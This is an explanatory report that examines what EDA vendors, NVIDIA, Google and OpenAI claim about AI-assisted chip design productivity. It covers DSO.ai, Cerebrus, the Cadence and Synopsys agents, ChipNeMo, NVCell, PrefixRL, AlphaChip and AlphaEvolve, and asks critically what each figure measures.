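# What chip-industry firms claim about AI-assisted chip design productivity

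## How is a chip designed, and what can a productivity figure mean?

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design computer chips and check them before manufacture. A modern processor holds billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so every chip company depends on this software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold more than 85% of the EDA market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). All three now sell tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) and advertise large gains in productivity. NVIDIA and Google, which design AI chips, report gains from AI in their own design work.

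These claims matter outside the industry because AI runs on chips. If AI helps engineers design better chips sooner, those chips can run better AI, which can help design the next chips. To estimate how fast this hardware feedback loop could run, we need to know what the productivity figures measure. A chip project passes through a dozen or so stages at several companies, and a figure may cover only one stage.

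### From idea to tape-out

The design of an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, begins when the company that will sell or use it decides what the chip is for and how much better it must be than its predecessor. Engineers express these targets as power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much electricity the chip draws, how fast it computes and how much silicon it covers. Area matters because silicon costs money. The three goals conflict, since transistors that drive more current also leak more power.

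Architects at the same company then decide the number and size of the computing units, the amount of memory and the links between them. They produce block diagrams and a rough floor plan with an area budget for each block. Designers turn these into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through the circuits at each tick of the chip's clock and is written in a language such as SystemVerilog. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that in most large chips only 20–30% of the RTL is custom work and the rest comes from earlier designs or from suppliers such as Arm.

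Verification engineers check that the RTL behaves as the specification requires. They write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated copy of the design and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. An engineer defines which inputs are valid, and the software generates millions of random inputs within those limits. For critical parts, engineers also use formal tools, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input but work less well on large designs. One full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor core-hours. When the tests have covered enough of the design and no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the RTL.

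Physical design comes next. Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made layouts. The library usually comes from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip, such as TSMC. Place-and-route software positions the millions of cells and runs the wires between them through as many as 19 layers of metal. The EDA firm supplies these programs, and engineers at the chip designer or a hired partner such as Broadcom run them. If a signal arrives too late, the engineers rework the layout or even the RTL. The final checks, or signoff, confirm that the layout obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules, matches the netlist and meets its timing and power limits. The finished layout then goes to the foundry, a handover that engineers call tape-out.

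Because these stages overlap and repeat, figures for how long each one takes are hard to find. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs processors, estimates that a new leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. A single pass through the whole set of design tools takes months even for a large team, according to *VeriLoC* (2025). Verification is the largest part of a project by most accounts. It takes roughly half of project time according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry, and up to 70% of project effort according to Wong and colleagues. These figures can both be right because effort includes how many people work on a task as well as how long they spend on it.

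### From tape-out to delivery

The foundry first makes the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. One set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. The foundry then puts silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication in one passage and 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in another. Some of the difference reflects the manufacturing process. EMSNow, an electronics trade site, gives about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 for advanced ones, which would usually include those for AI accelerators. Specialist plants or the foundry itself then cut up the wafers, package the chips and test them. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, estimates that this can add four to eight weeks.

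The chip designer's engineers now examine the first working samples and usually find something wrong. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Harry Foster, 2026), a commentary on the same survey, says that only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported success with the first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Each repair that changes the layout requires a partial or full set of new masks and another manufacturing run.

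NVIDIA's Rubin chips were due to begin production shipments about a year after tape-out, the point at which design work is usually considered finished. In August 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had already taped out six Rubin chips, according to press accounts in TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025). In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that production shipments would begin that fall.

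### Three kinds of AI in the design tools

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. To lay out a chip, the program places large blocks one at a time within an outline. Other software then scores the layout, for instance on wire length and how crowded the wires are, and the program adjusts its later choices toward layouts that score well. Engineers can also use the method to choose settings for an existing design tool. Each attempt is then one run of the tool, scored by the resulting PPA. A program of this kind does one job with a measurable goal and doesn't need a written specification.

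Language models can read and write RTL because it is text. An engineer can ask one what an error message means, or have it draft a block of RTL or a script for a design tool. The engineer still runs the tools and decides what to keep, which is why *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the early uses of language models in chip design as advisory.

An agent is a language model that runs the tools itself. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for RTL as two loops. In the quick inner loop, the agent writes code, sends it to a compiler and fixes any errors. In the slow outer loop, it simulates the code, traces wrong outputs to their cause and tries again. Conventional tools still make the final check on correctness, which partly addresses the worry about using a fallible model on a design that tolerates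 no mistakes, but a test can only catch what somebody thought to test. Liu and colleagues add that an agent can succeed at its own stage and still produce a result the next stage can't use, since an out-of-date file of timing constraints is enough to spoil a correct netlist.

Agents are recent. Liu and colleagues found one published agent system from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. Firms sell agents alongside the older methods. Siemens (2026), for example, presents a single strategy that includes both reinforcement learning inside its tools and agents that operate several tools. A claim about "AI" from an EDA firm may therefore refer to either.

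### Three results that share one name

A firm that reports higher productivity may mean that engineers spent fewer hours on a task, that a project took less calendar time, or that the same effort produced a better chip. Each of these can change almost independently of the others.

Suppose that an accelerator takes 104 weeks from first plans to first shipment: 22 for architecture and RTL, 32 for verification, 14 for physical design and final checks, and 36 for everything after tape-out. These numbers are invented, but surveys cited in *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (2025) provide a real breakdown of verification time: 44% debugging, 21% running simulations, 19% writing testbenches and 13% planning tests. Writing testbenches would therefore take about six weeks, or 2,400 hours of work for a team of ten engineers.

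Now an AI tool makes testbench writing ten times faster. The ten engineers need 240 hours in total and finish in three working days. If a task of *t* weeks in a project of *T* weeks becomes *s* times faster, and nothing else changes, the project takes *T* − *t*(1 − 1/*s*) weeks. Here that is 104 − 5.4, or 98.6 weeks, so a tenfold gain on the task shortens the project by about 5%. A tool that wrote testbenches instantly would save only another four calendar days or so. If the engineers had been writing the testbenches while their colleagues were still finishing the RTL, the delivery date might not move at all.

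| What becomes ten times faster | Time on that work, before and after | Whole project | Calendar time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing testbenches | 6 weeks → 0.6 | 98.6 weeks | 5% |
| Debugging | 14 weeks → 1.4 | 91.4 weeks | 12% |
| All of verification | 32 weeks → 3.2 | 75.2 weeks | 28% |

The bottom row is generous, because faster writing does not reduce the computer time that simulations take. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies a similar division to whole projects and assumes a speed-up of only 1.00 to 1.10 times for fabrication and assembly.

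A tool can also shorten the schedule by more than it reduces engineers' hours. One that saved no labour but caught the one bug that would have forced new masks and a second manufacturing run could bring delivery forward by months. In the invented project, that would be several times the gain from the fast testbenches, but it wouldn't show up in a count of engineer-hours before tape-out.

A better chip for the same effort shows up as a gain in PPA, and these gains tend to be percentages rather than multiples. Wong and colleagues report that the largest chip designers develop their own standard cells with TSMC and gain as much as 15% in PPA over the standard libraries. A chip that draws 5% less power does so for years in every data centre that uses it, whereas engineer-hours are saved once, so a PPA gain can matter even if it looks small next to "ten times faster". A team with a faster tool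 can either finish early or use the spare weeks to try more layouts and ship a better chip on the original date.

### What to ask of a figure

The meaning of a productivity figure depends on which task it covers and when timing starts and stops. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had developed an AI chip, Jalapeño, in nine months. The announcement's summary describes this as the time from design to production, but its fuller account describes it as the time from initial design to tape-out, which excludes all of the foundry's work. Release dates can also mislead. Meta (2026) says it can release a new AI chip every six months or less, while the industry typically takes one to two years. Yet Meta also writes that hardware often reaches production two years after engineers plan it around forecast workloads. These claims can both be true because several generations are in development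 at once. The usual problem with research results is that the designs tested are small. Zang and colleagues warn that a popular test of AI-written RTL uses small, isolated modules, and that a high score on it is weak evidence of success on a full chip, where much of the difficulty lies in making the modules work together.

A productivity figure also depends on its baseline. "Five times faster" could mean faster than an engineer working by hand, than the seller's own previous tool, or than somebody's guess at how long the job would have taken. Chip design has been heavily automated since the 1980s, and a good team already has scripts for its routine work, so a comparison with purely manual work exaggerates the gain from any new tool. Other things besides the tool may also have changed. OpenAI attributes Jalapeño's fast development to close work between its software and hardware engineers,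 Broadcom's experience, and the use of its own models on parts of the design, but does not say how much time each one saved.

In July 2026 Synopsys claimed that a new agent could deliver validated RTL up to 50 times faster, as Burke reports in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (2026). An "up to" figure gives the best case, so the typical gain could be 40 times or only two.

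Firms can easily leave costs out of a productivity figure. Agents call language models many times and start many runs of the design tools, and each run needs servers and usually a paid licence. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) names efficiency as a major concern as these systems grow, and calls for smaller models and cost-aware reasoning. Someone also has to connect the agent to the company's existing tools and review what it produces. If a firm counts the hours an agent saves but not the hours its engineers spend checking the agent's work, the figure will be too high.

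Finally, the meaning of a productivity figure depends on who measured it. Surveys of users help somewhat, but they record impressions. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, and only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. Improved productivity was among the benefits they reported most often. However, nobody timed their work, the survey defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning methods, and Siemens sells AI verification tools.

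Nearly everyone who publishes a figure in this field has a reason to want a high one. High figures help EDA firms sell licences and justify charging extra for agents. NVIDIA benefits both as a chip designer, because it looks fast, and as a supplier, because the agents that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens showed in July 2026 all use its AI software. Google rents out its own AI chips, so evidence that AI improves them also helps advertise them. An AI developer such as OpenAI can point to a chip as proof that its models do serious engineering, and can tell investors that the cost of computing will keep falling.

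## What do Synopsys and Cadence say their tools achieve?

Synopsys and Cadence have sold AI tools for chip layout for several years and recently added agents. The layout tools are better supported by evidence, because customers have used them to design chips that were then manufactured. The companies advertise much larger gains for the agents, but the evidence for the agents comes mostly from demonstrations and early trials.

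### How DSO.ai and Cerebrus work

DSO.ai, from Synopsys, and Cerebrus, from Cadence, repeatedly run the synthesis and place-and-route programs that engineers already use, searching for the settings that produce the best layout. The many settings include how tightly to pack the cells and how much effort to spend on timing before turning to power. Ten settings with four options each give more than a million combinations. If one run takes a day, trying them all in turn would take nearly 2,900 years. An experienced engineer picks a few promising combinations, waits for the results and adjusts.

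The AI tools automate this routine:

1. An engineer supplies the design, the PPA goals and the settings that the tool may change.
2. The tool starts many runs at once on different servers, each with different settings.
3. It scores the finished layouts on PPA.
4. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to predict which settings will do better, and the tool starts another batch.
5. When the goals are met or the computing budget runs out, the engineer reviews the best layouts.

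Cadence (2021) adds that Cerebrus can carry what it has learned from one design to the next, which should shorten later searches.

The method replaces engineers' time with computing time. With 50 servers and ten rounds of day-long runs, a tool could try 500 layouts in ten days, while an engineer who ran one a day would try ten. The tool's search would use fifty times as much computing. Cadence describes a single engineer optimising many blocks of a chip at once, so its productivity figure seems mainly to measure how much layout each engineer can handle, and project schedules may shorten by much less. Synopsys and Cadence both say their tools use computing resources efficiently, but they give no server-hours or licence costs in their announcements.

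### Headline figures and customers' results

Synopsys (2023) published figures for DSO.ai when customers had completed 100 tape-outs with it. Cadence gave figures for Cerebrus when it launched the tool in 2021, and added results from MediaTek, a phone-chip designer, in 2022.

| Tool and seller's headline | Customer | Customer's result |
|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai: over 3x productivity, up to 25% less power | STMicroelectronics | Over 3x productivity in exploring PPA options |
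| | SK hynix | 15% less cell area, 5% smaller die |
| Cerebrus: up to 10x productivity, up to 20% better PPA | Samsung Foundry | Over 8% less power on some critical blocks |
| | Renesas | Over 10% better design performance |
| | MediaTek | 5% less area, over 6% less power on one block |

Most of the customers' gains in power, performance and area are well below the headline figures. Cadence's tenfold figure is also relative to "a manual approach", which is an easy baseline to beat. STMicroelectronics's threefold gain covers only the search for better layouts, not RTL design, verification or foundry work.

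An improvement to part of a chip is also a smaller percentage improvement to the whole chip. At SK hynix, the standard cells took up 15% less area, but the die, the finished piece of silicon, shrank by only 5%, probably because much of a memory company's die is not made up of standard cells. MediaTek's saving was on one block of a larger chip. If that block covered a fifth of the chip, a 5% saving would make the chip 1% smaller.

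Samsung Foundry is the only one of these customers to compare elapsed times. Its vice president Sangyun Kim said the power reduction took "just a few days versus many months of manual effort", but did not say how many engineers or servers either approach used.

Synopsys (2024) later claimed a gain of more than 10% in power, performance and area (PPA) and turnaround up to ten times faster than optimisation without AI. It did not name a customer for either figure. Turnaround measures elapsed time, so the change from "over 3x" to "up to 10x" doesn't show that DSO.ai became three times better in a year.

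Both firms also count tape-outs. Synopsys reported 100 in February 2023 and "hundreds" in March 2024, and Cadence (2026) reported more than 1,000 for its optimisation tools and AI assistants together. A customer that tapes out a chip then pays for masks and manufacture, so the counts are good evidence that engineers trust the layouts. The size of the gain is hard to judge from them, because a chip can count if the tool worked on one block, and nobody knows what the same team would have produced without the tool. The counts also leave out customers who tried the software and gave it up. Shankar Krishnamoorthy, then head of Synopsys's EDA group, said that designers saw significant gains "in every case" among the first 100, but Synopsys did not publish the individual results.

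### The agents of 2025 and 2026

Cadence launched Cerebrus AI Studio in May 2025. It extends the search from single blocks to a whole system-on-chip, a chip that combines processors, memory and other functions, and adds agents that manage the work. Cadence's *Transforming Chip Design with Agentic AI* (2025) claims that the product speeds up a whole chip's time to market fivefold. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the invented 104-week project in the previous section would have to finish in 21 weeks, and 36 of its weeks come after tape-out. Even if physical design took no time, the project would be only 14 weeks shorter. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the layout stage alone.

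Samsung's results with the product are more modest. Its research centre in Austin reported an overall productivity gain of 4x, with a few engineers optimising several blocks, and its Indian research arm reported PPA gains of 8% to 11% on parts of a chip. Neither said how long a project took before and after adopting the product.

ChipStack, which Cadence acquired in November 2025 and launched as a product in February 2026, works on the earlier stages. Its agents write RTL and testbenches, plan tests, run Cadence's simulation and formal tools, and try to fix the bugs they find. Cadence claimed productivity gains of up to 10x. Altera, which makes reprogrammable chips, reported about 10x less verification effort "in some areas". Tenstorrent, an AI chip company, tried the agent on three important blocks for three months and reported cutting verification time by up to 4x. Tenstorrent's result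 is more informative because the company gave the trial's scope and duration, though three blocks are a small sample. ChipStack was then in early deployment, and Qualcomm, another early user, described its work as an evaluation and gave no figure.

Four months later, Cadence raised the claim to more than 40x for RTL validation, with a five-week verification loop finishing in less than a day. The announcement, in Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*, covers a newer, more autonomous version of ChipStack that Cadence had not yet released. Its example is NVIDIA, whose engineers "will use" the agents to run hundreds of simulations each. Because this describes planned use, the 40x is at least partly a forecast.

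By September 2025, Synopsys had shown only a first prototype of AgentEngineer, its agent technology (Synopsys, 2025). In July 2026 it demonstrated a verification agent that breaks a specification into goals, assigns them to specialised agents, and keeps testing and debugging until the tests cover enough of the design. Synopsys (2026) claimed that the agent delivers validated RTL up to 50x faster, with 20% better coverage. A footnote gives the baseline as "traditional verification workflows not powered by AgentEngineer technology", which could mean anything from manual work to a highly automated process. The announcement doesn't identify the design or its size. Customers were still evaluating the agent at the time.

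In the same week, Synopsys announced a debugging agent developed with Microsoft. According to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Agentic AI Chip Design with AMD and Microsoft*, debugging cycles were 25% to 40% shorter in early evaluations. AMD, which designs processors and AI chips, was evaluating the technology, but Synopsys did not say that AMD had measured this result. A 40% reduction makes debugging about 1.7 times faster, far less than 50 times.

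The two agents do different jobs, so the figures don't contradict each other. But debugging takes about 44% of verification time in the surveys cited earlier. If an agent shortens it by 40%, the remaining debugging still takes 26% of the original verification time. Even if every other verification task became instant, verification would be less than four times faster. A 50x gain across a real project would therefore require debugging to speed up far more than it did in the early evaluations. In the invented project, the debugging agent would save a useful three and a half to six weeks out of 104.

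On 28 September 2026 Synopsys put its agents on a common platform, Autopilot, which gives them shared memory, security controls and access to design tools. The launch announcement, published by Design & Reuse as *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, repeats the claim of up to 50x for verification and also lists a "30% productivity boost". Synopsys does not explain how the two figures relate. The larger may come from a favourable task and the smaller from wider use.

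Two days later Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a language model they will train to operate Synopsys's tools as an expert would. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* reports that the two firms will share the revenue and that some chip companies have begun early work with the technology. The two firms gave no performance figures.

OpenAI published figures for its own models in November. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that it fitted a year's worth of development into less than five months. The 14% in the title is the best result on important blocks of the chip. According to *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the models rewrote the RTL of designs that engineers had already optimised heavily, and AMD included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent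 for manufacture. On blocks of a future AMD processor, the gains were below 10%. These results are stronger than a demonstration because AMD adopted some of the changes, but the gains are on parts of a chip, and the year is an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

The largest claims are about the products with the shortest record of use. DSO.ai and Cerebrus are established commercial products, and Cadence has launched Cerebrus AI Studio and the original ChipStack. Autopilot and its agents were not yet on general sale when they were launched. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Expands Agentic AI Across Semiconductor Design With AgentEngineer and Autopilot* reports that general sale is planned for the end of 2026 and that there have been more than 50 customer engagements. GPT-Synopsys has no announced release date.

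NVIDIA appears in many of these announcements, but its business ties to the sellers make its praise somewhat less reliable. It is both a customer and a supplier, and it also owns part of Synopsys. Synopsys (2025) announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA had bought $2 billion of its stock as part of a partnership that includes joint marketing.

### Can outsiders check the claims?

None of the figures above comes from an independent test. In a fair test, an expert team and the AI tool would work on the same designs with the same cell library, computing budget and deadline, and the testers would publish every result, including the failures. No outside group appears to have run such a test on DSO.ai, Cerebrus or the new agents.

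Customers may know how well a tool works but be unable to publish their results. Licences for commercial EDA software commonly forbid them to publish benchmark results without the seller's permission, so academic papers often refer to a product only as "a commercial tool". Chip companies also rarely release their designs, and foundries restrict what engineers can publish about the latest manufacturing processes.

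### The dispute over AlphaChip

Outsiders have been able to examine the system Google now calls AlphaChip more closely, because Google published a paper about it and later released code. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Another program then adds the standard cells. Full layout runs would take too long during training, so the system scores each layout using quick estimates of wire length, crowding and cell density.

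In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that the method produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts on all the main measures. They tested it on blocks of Google's own AI chips, which outsiders could not obtain.

Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a welcoming commentary for the same issue, then tried to reproduce the work with Cheng and other colleagues. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they rebuilt missing parts of Google's code and tested it on public designs. They also ran simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve the score, and accepts some that worsen it, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck.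 Simulated annealing usually scored better than Google's method, and human experts and a Cadence tool generally produced finished layouts with shorter wiring than Google's method did. The group also found that Google's code started from cell positions worked out by a commercial tool, and that results got worse without them.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had moved to Synopsys, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), arguing that the *Nature* paper had left out essential details, used weak baselines and reached conclusions its data did not support. He ran no new experiments, but combined the San Diego results with those of an internal Google study.

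*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, argues that Kahng's group did not test the published method. It says the group skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chip blocks before it sees a new one. It says the group also used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather training experience, half as many graphics processors, and older manufacturing technologies than Google's. According to the paper, the starting positions served only to group cells together and did not affect the quality of the result. The paper also notes that Markov worked for a company that sells competing software, and that Google had used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips.

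The objection about pre-training is serious, because learning from earlier designs was central to the *Nature* paper. Google had not released a pre-trained model when Kahng's group ran its tests. The group could have pre-trained the system on other blocks, though not on Google's own chip blocks. Google says in its reply that the released code supported this. *Nature* attached a warning about the paper's performance claims in 2023, and Kahng's commentary was retracted. In 2024 the journal removed the warning after a review and published an addendum from Google, which also released a pre-trained model.

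Kahng's group tested the released model again in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025) and added designs in a more modern process. Simulated annealing and the commercial tool still generally did better than AlphaChip. Google can still answer that public test designs differ from its own chips and that its engineers choose AlphaChip's layouts for production. That choice is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful inside Google, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative given the same computing power. Outsiders can't settle that without the blocks Google keeps private.

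## What do NVIDIA and Google report from designing their own chips?

Neither NVIDIA nor Google has published a figure for how much AI shortens a whole chip project, though both run such projects and should know better than any software seller. Their published results cover individual tasks, and the gains on a few of those are very large.

### ChipNeMo, NVIDIA's in-house language model

A general-purpose language model can't explain how NVIDIA's next graphics processing unit (GPU) works, because the design documents are secret. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how NVIDIA's researchers tried to get round this by training models on the company's own files.

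NVIDIA's researchers started from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta had released for others to build on. They continued its training on about 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of internal material, including RTL, testbenches, specifications and bug reports. They also included some Wikipedia text and public code so that the models would keep their general knowledge. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, this training took about 20,500 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 128 GPUs. Llama 2's original training had taken more than 80 times as many GPU-hours. The researchers then taught the models to answer questions, mostly with general conversations but also with about 1,400 examples that chip experts had written. For the chatbot, they added a search step that finds relevant passages in the internal documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

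*ChipNeMo* reported in its first version that an adapted model could match a general one up to five times its size. A later version added the 70-billion-parameter model and compared it with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers trained several variants, and the table shows the one that learned from the experts' examples.

| Task | Scale | ChipNeMo 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no search | 1–7 | 4.80 | 2.84 |
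| Chatbot, with search | 1–7 | 5.26 | 4.52 |
| Easy scripts, in-house tool | % solved in five tries | 49% | 0% |
| Easy scripts, timing tool | % solved in five tries | 45% | 20% |
| Hard scripts, in-house tool | 0–10 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Hard scripts, timing tool | 0–10 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Bug summary, technical | 1–7 | 5.05 | 6.30 |
| Bug summary, for managers | 1–7 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| Suggesting who should handle a bug | 1–7 | 4.27 | 6.00 |

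For the chatbot test, designers wrote 88 questions about specifications, testbenches and the company's build system, and human judges rated the answers. ChipNeMo's lead over GPT-4 shrank from about two points to less than one when both could search the documents. Much of its advantage therefore came from access to private information, which a company can also give to a general model. The paper's introduction gives a higher chatbot score of 6.0, which matches a different variant's result on only the questions where the search found the right passage. That variant scored 5.68 over all 88 questions.

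The easy scripts needed only a few lines of code. GPT-4 scored zero with the in-house tool because it had never seen the tool's commands, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model writes better code. The hard scripts came from engineers' real work, and ChipNeMo's best score on them was below 4 out of 10. Searching for the right commands raised its success on easy scripts to 77% and 84% but lowered its scores on the hard ones. GPT-4 won every comparison on the 30 bug reports, which already contained most of what a model needed.

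These scores are all for answers, and Liu, Ene and colleagues did not measure how long engineers took with and without ChipNeMo. They had reasons to expect it to save time, since NVIDIA's internal studies found that a typical designer spends up to 60% of their time on debugging and checklist tasks, and the expert who knows the answer may be on another continent. They also built an interface in which engineers could run a generated script and see how many corrections it needed. They did not publish those counts, which would have been a start towards measuring time.

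NVIDIA was still using ChipNeMo in March 2026, when its chief scientist, Bill Dally, discussed the company's design tools with Google's Jeff Dean at GTC, NVIDIA's annual conference. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026) reports that ChipNeMo answers junior engineers' questions, summarises bug reports and assigns each bug to the right designer. The 2023 model trailed GPT-4 most on assigning bugs, so NVIDIA has probably improved or replaced the underlying model since. In PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on*, Dally says that senior designers used to spend "an enormous amount of their time" explaining simple things to junior ones. He calls freeing them from this one of the biggest gains, but doesn't say how many hours it saves. NVIDIA's engineers are also due to use ChipStack, the Cadence agents described earlier.

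### NVCell

NVIDIA has to adapt its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to each new manufacturing process, because each process has its own rules for how small the parts of a cell can be and how close together they can sit. Dally says this used to take eight people about ten months. He says a program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, and that its cells match or beat the human versions on size, power and delay.

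NVCell includes a reinforcement-learning agent that repairs layouts. A rule checker marks every place where a layout breaks the foundry's rules, and the agent changes the layout to remove the violations. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the agent receives a reward for each violation it clears and a small penalty for each step. It therefore learns to reach a legal layout in as few steps as possible.

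The speed-up is very large. Eight people working for ten months (80 person-months) finished fewer than two cells each per working day, while NVCell needs about 15 seconds per cell if "overnight" means 12 hours. Dally's figure is clearer than most in this field because he gives the task, the size of the team, and the time before and after. It doesn't include the work of building NVCell, which Dally said was on its second or third version, or any time engineers spend checking the finished cells.

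The effect on a whole chip project is much smaller. A project with 300 engineers over two years uses 7,200 person-months, so 80 person-months is about 1% of the work, and less per chip if several chips share the library. The delivery date might not move at all. In the invented 104-week project from the first section, a team that began adapting the cells at the start would finish by about week 43 even without NVCell, and physical design doesn't start until week 54. NVCell might do more to improve the chip than to deliver it earlier, because engineers could redo the library with little effort when the foundry changes its rules, or try different cell designs and keep the best.

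NVIDIA's researchers first published NVCell in 2021, so the company has had at least some of this gain for years. The job already takes only one night, so speeding it up further would save little time.

### PrefixRL

NVIDIA's other reinforcement-learning system, PrefixRL, designs arithmetic circuits such as adders. When a circuit adds two binary numbers, each column may pass a carry to the next, just as in addition on paper. In the simplest adder, the carry travels through every column in turn, which is slow for 64-bit numbers. Faster adders have extra circuits that compute the carries for groups of columns in advance, but the extra circuits take up space and use power. Engineers have studied where to put them since the 1950s.

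PrefixRL treats adder design like a video game, in which an agent tries different arrangements and earns a reward when the adder meets its timing target with little area and power. Finishing earlier than the target has no benefit, so the goal is the smallest, lowest-power adder that is just fast enough. Dally said the results are "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with" and are 20% to 30% better than human designs.

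Dally did not say whether "better" referred to area, power or some combination. The baseline was human designs, but commercial synthesis software can choose an adder's structure automatically, so a fairer test would compare PrefixRL with the best adder that such software produces.

As with MediaTek's single block, the saving would be a smaller percentage of the whole chip, especially for power. In the same conversation, Dally said that a low-precision multiplication and addition uses about 10 femtojoules of energy, while fetching the data from external memory uses about 1,000 times as much. Chips reuse data after fetching it, so arithmetic accounts for more of the total energy than that ratio implies, but a better adder doesn't reduce the energy used to move data.

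### What still takes NVIDIA's engineers a long time

Dally called verification the "long pole", the stage that holds up everything else before tape-out. NVIDIA is looking for ways to use AI to prove more quickly that its designs work, but he gave no figure for its progress. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, the company still has to emulate its designs, which means running them on other hardware that imitates the unfinished chip.

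NVCell can try again thousands of times because a rule checker can determine within moments whether a cell is legal. Verification has no such quick check, because no single test can show that a design is free of serious bugs.

NVIDIA also uses agents at the start of a project to run many experiments on possible architectures and narrow the choice. Tom's Hardware reports that this greatly speeds up early decisions, but again gives no figure. Dally would like to say "Design me a new GPU", go skiing for a couple of days and come back to a finished design, but he said this was a long way off. He expects an eventual system to have a master agent directing specialised ones, which would negotiate over the architecture much as engineers do in meetings.

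NVIDIA uses AI in many parts of chip design, but that doesn't show how much sooner its chips arrive. A company's claim that it could no longer design its chips without AI, even if true, wouldn't show this either, because the same is true of ordinary EDA software. To estimate the effect on a project, we would need the length of similar projects before and after the company adopted AI, with some allowance for larger teams and more complicated chips. Dally gave before-and-after times for adapting the cell library, but not for designing a whole GPU.

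### AlphaEvolve and Google's TPUs

Google designs its own AI accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Besides AlphaChip, its layout system, it has used an agent called AlphaEvolve to improve the code that describes their circuits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop in which language models suggest changes and automatic tests decide which ones survive:

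1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores each new version.
2. The system picks an earlier version from its database, together with some others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes an edit. Google used two of its Gemini models, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for better ideas.
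4. The system applies the edit and scores the result, often with cheap tests first so that bad versions fail early.
5. The new version and its scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the current best, because an unusual approach may lead to something useful later. The tests protect against the language model's mistakes by giving bad suggestions low scores. The method therefore suits problems that a computer can score, which is also why NVCell and PrefixRL work.

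Google used AlphaEvolve to try to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices, without changing what the circuit did. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of the Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits. Bits that can't affect the answer still need wires and gates, so removing them makes a circuit smaller. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

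The white paper also says that ordinary synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process. The finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve's rewrite. Novikov and colleagues argue that making such changes in the RTL is useful because the optimisation happens earlier, and that the approach could reduce time to market. They give no figures for area, power or time saved on the circuit.

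Google does give figures for AlphaEvolve's work on software. AlphaEvolve made a key piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also reduced the time needed to optimise that code from months of engineering to days. Software gains are easier to measure because Google can run the old and new versions side by side.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as "a regular tool" for optimising the next generation of TPUs. In it, Jeff Dean said the agent had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chips. It isn't clear whether this is the circuit from 2025, though "counterintuitive" would be an odd description of that simple rewrite, which synthesis tools also found. A new circuit could be a more important gain, but Google gives no number for it.

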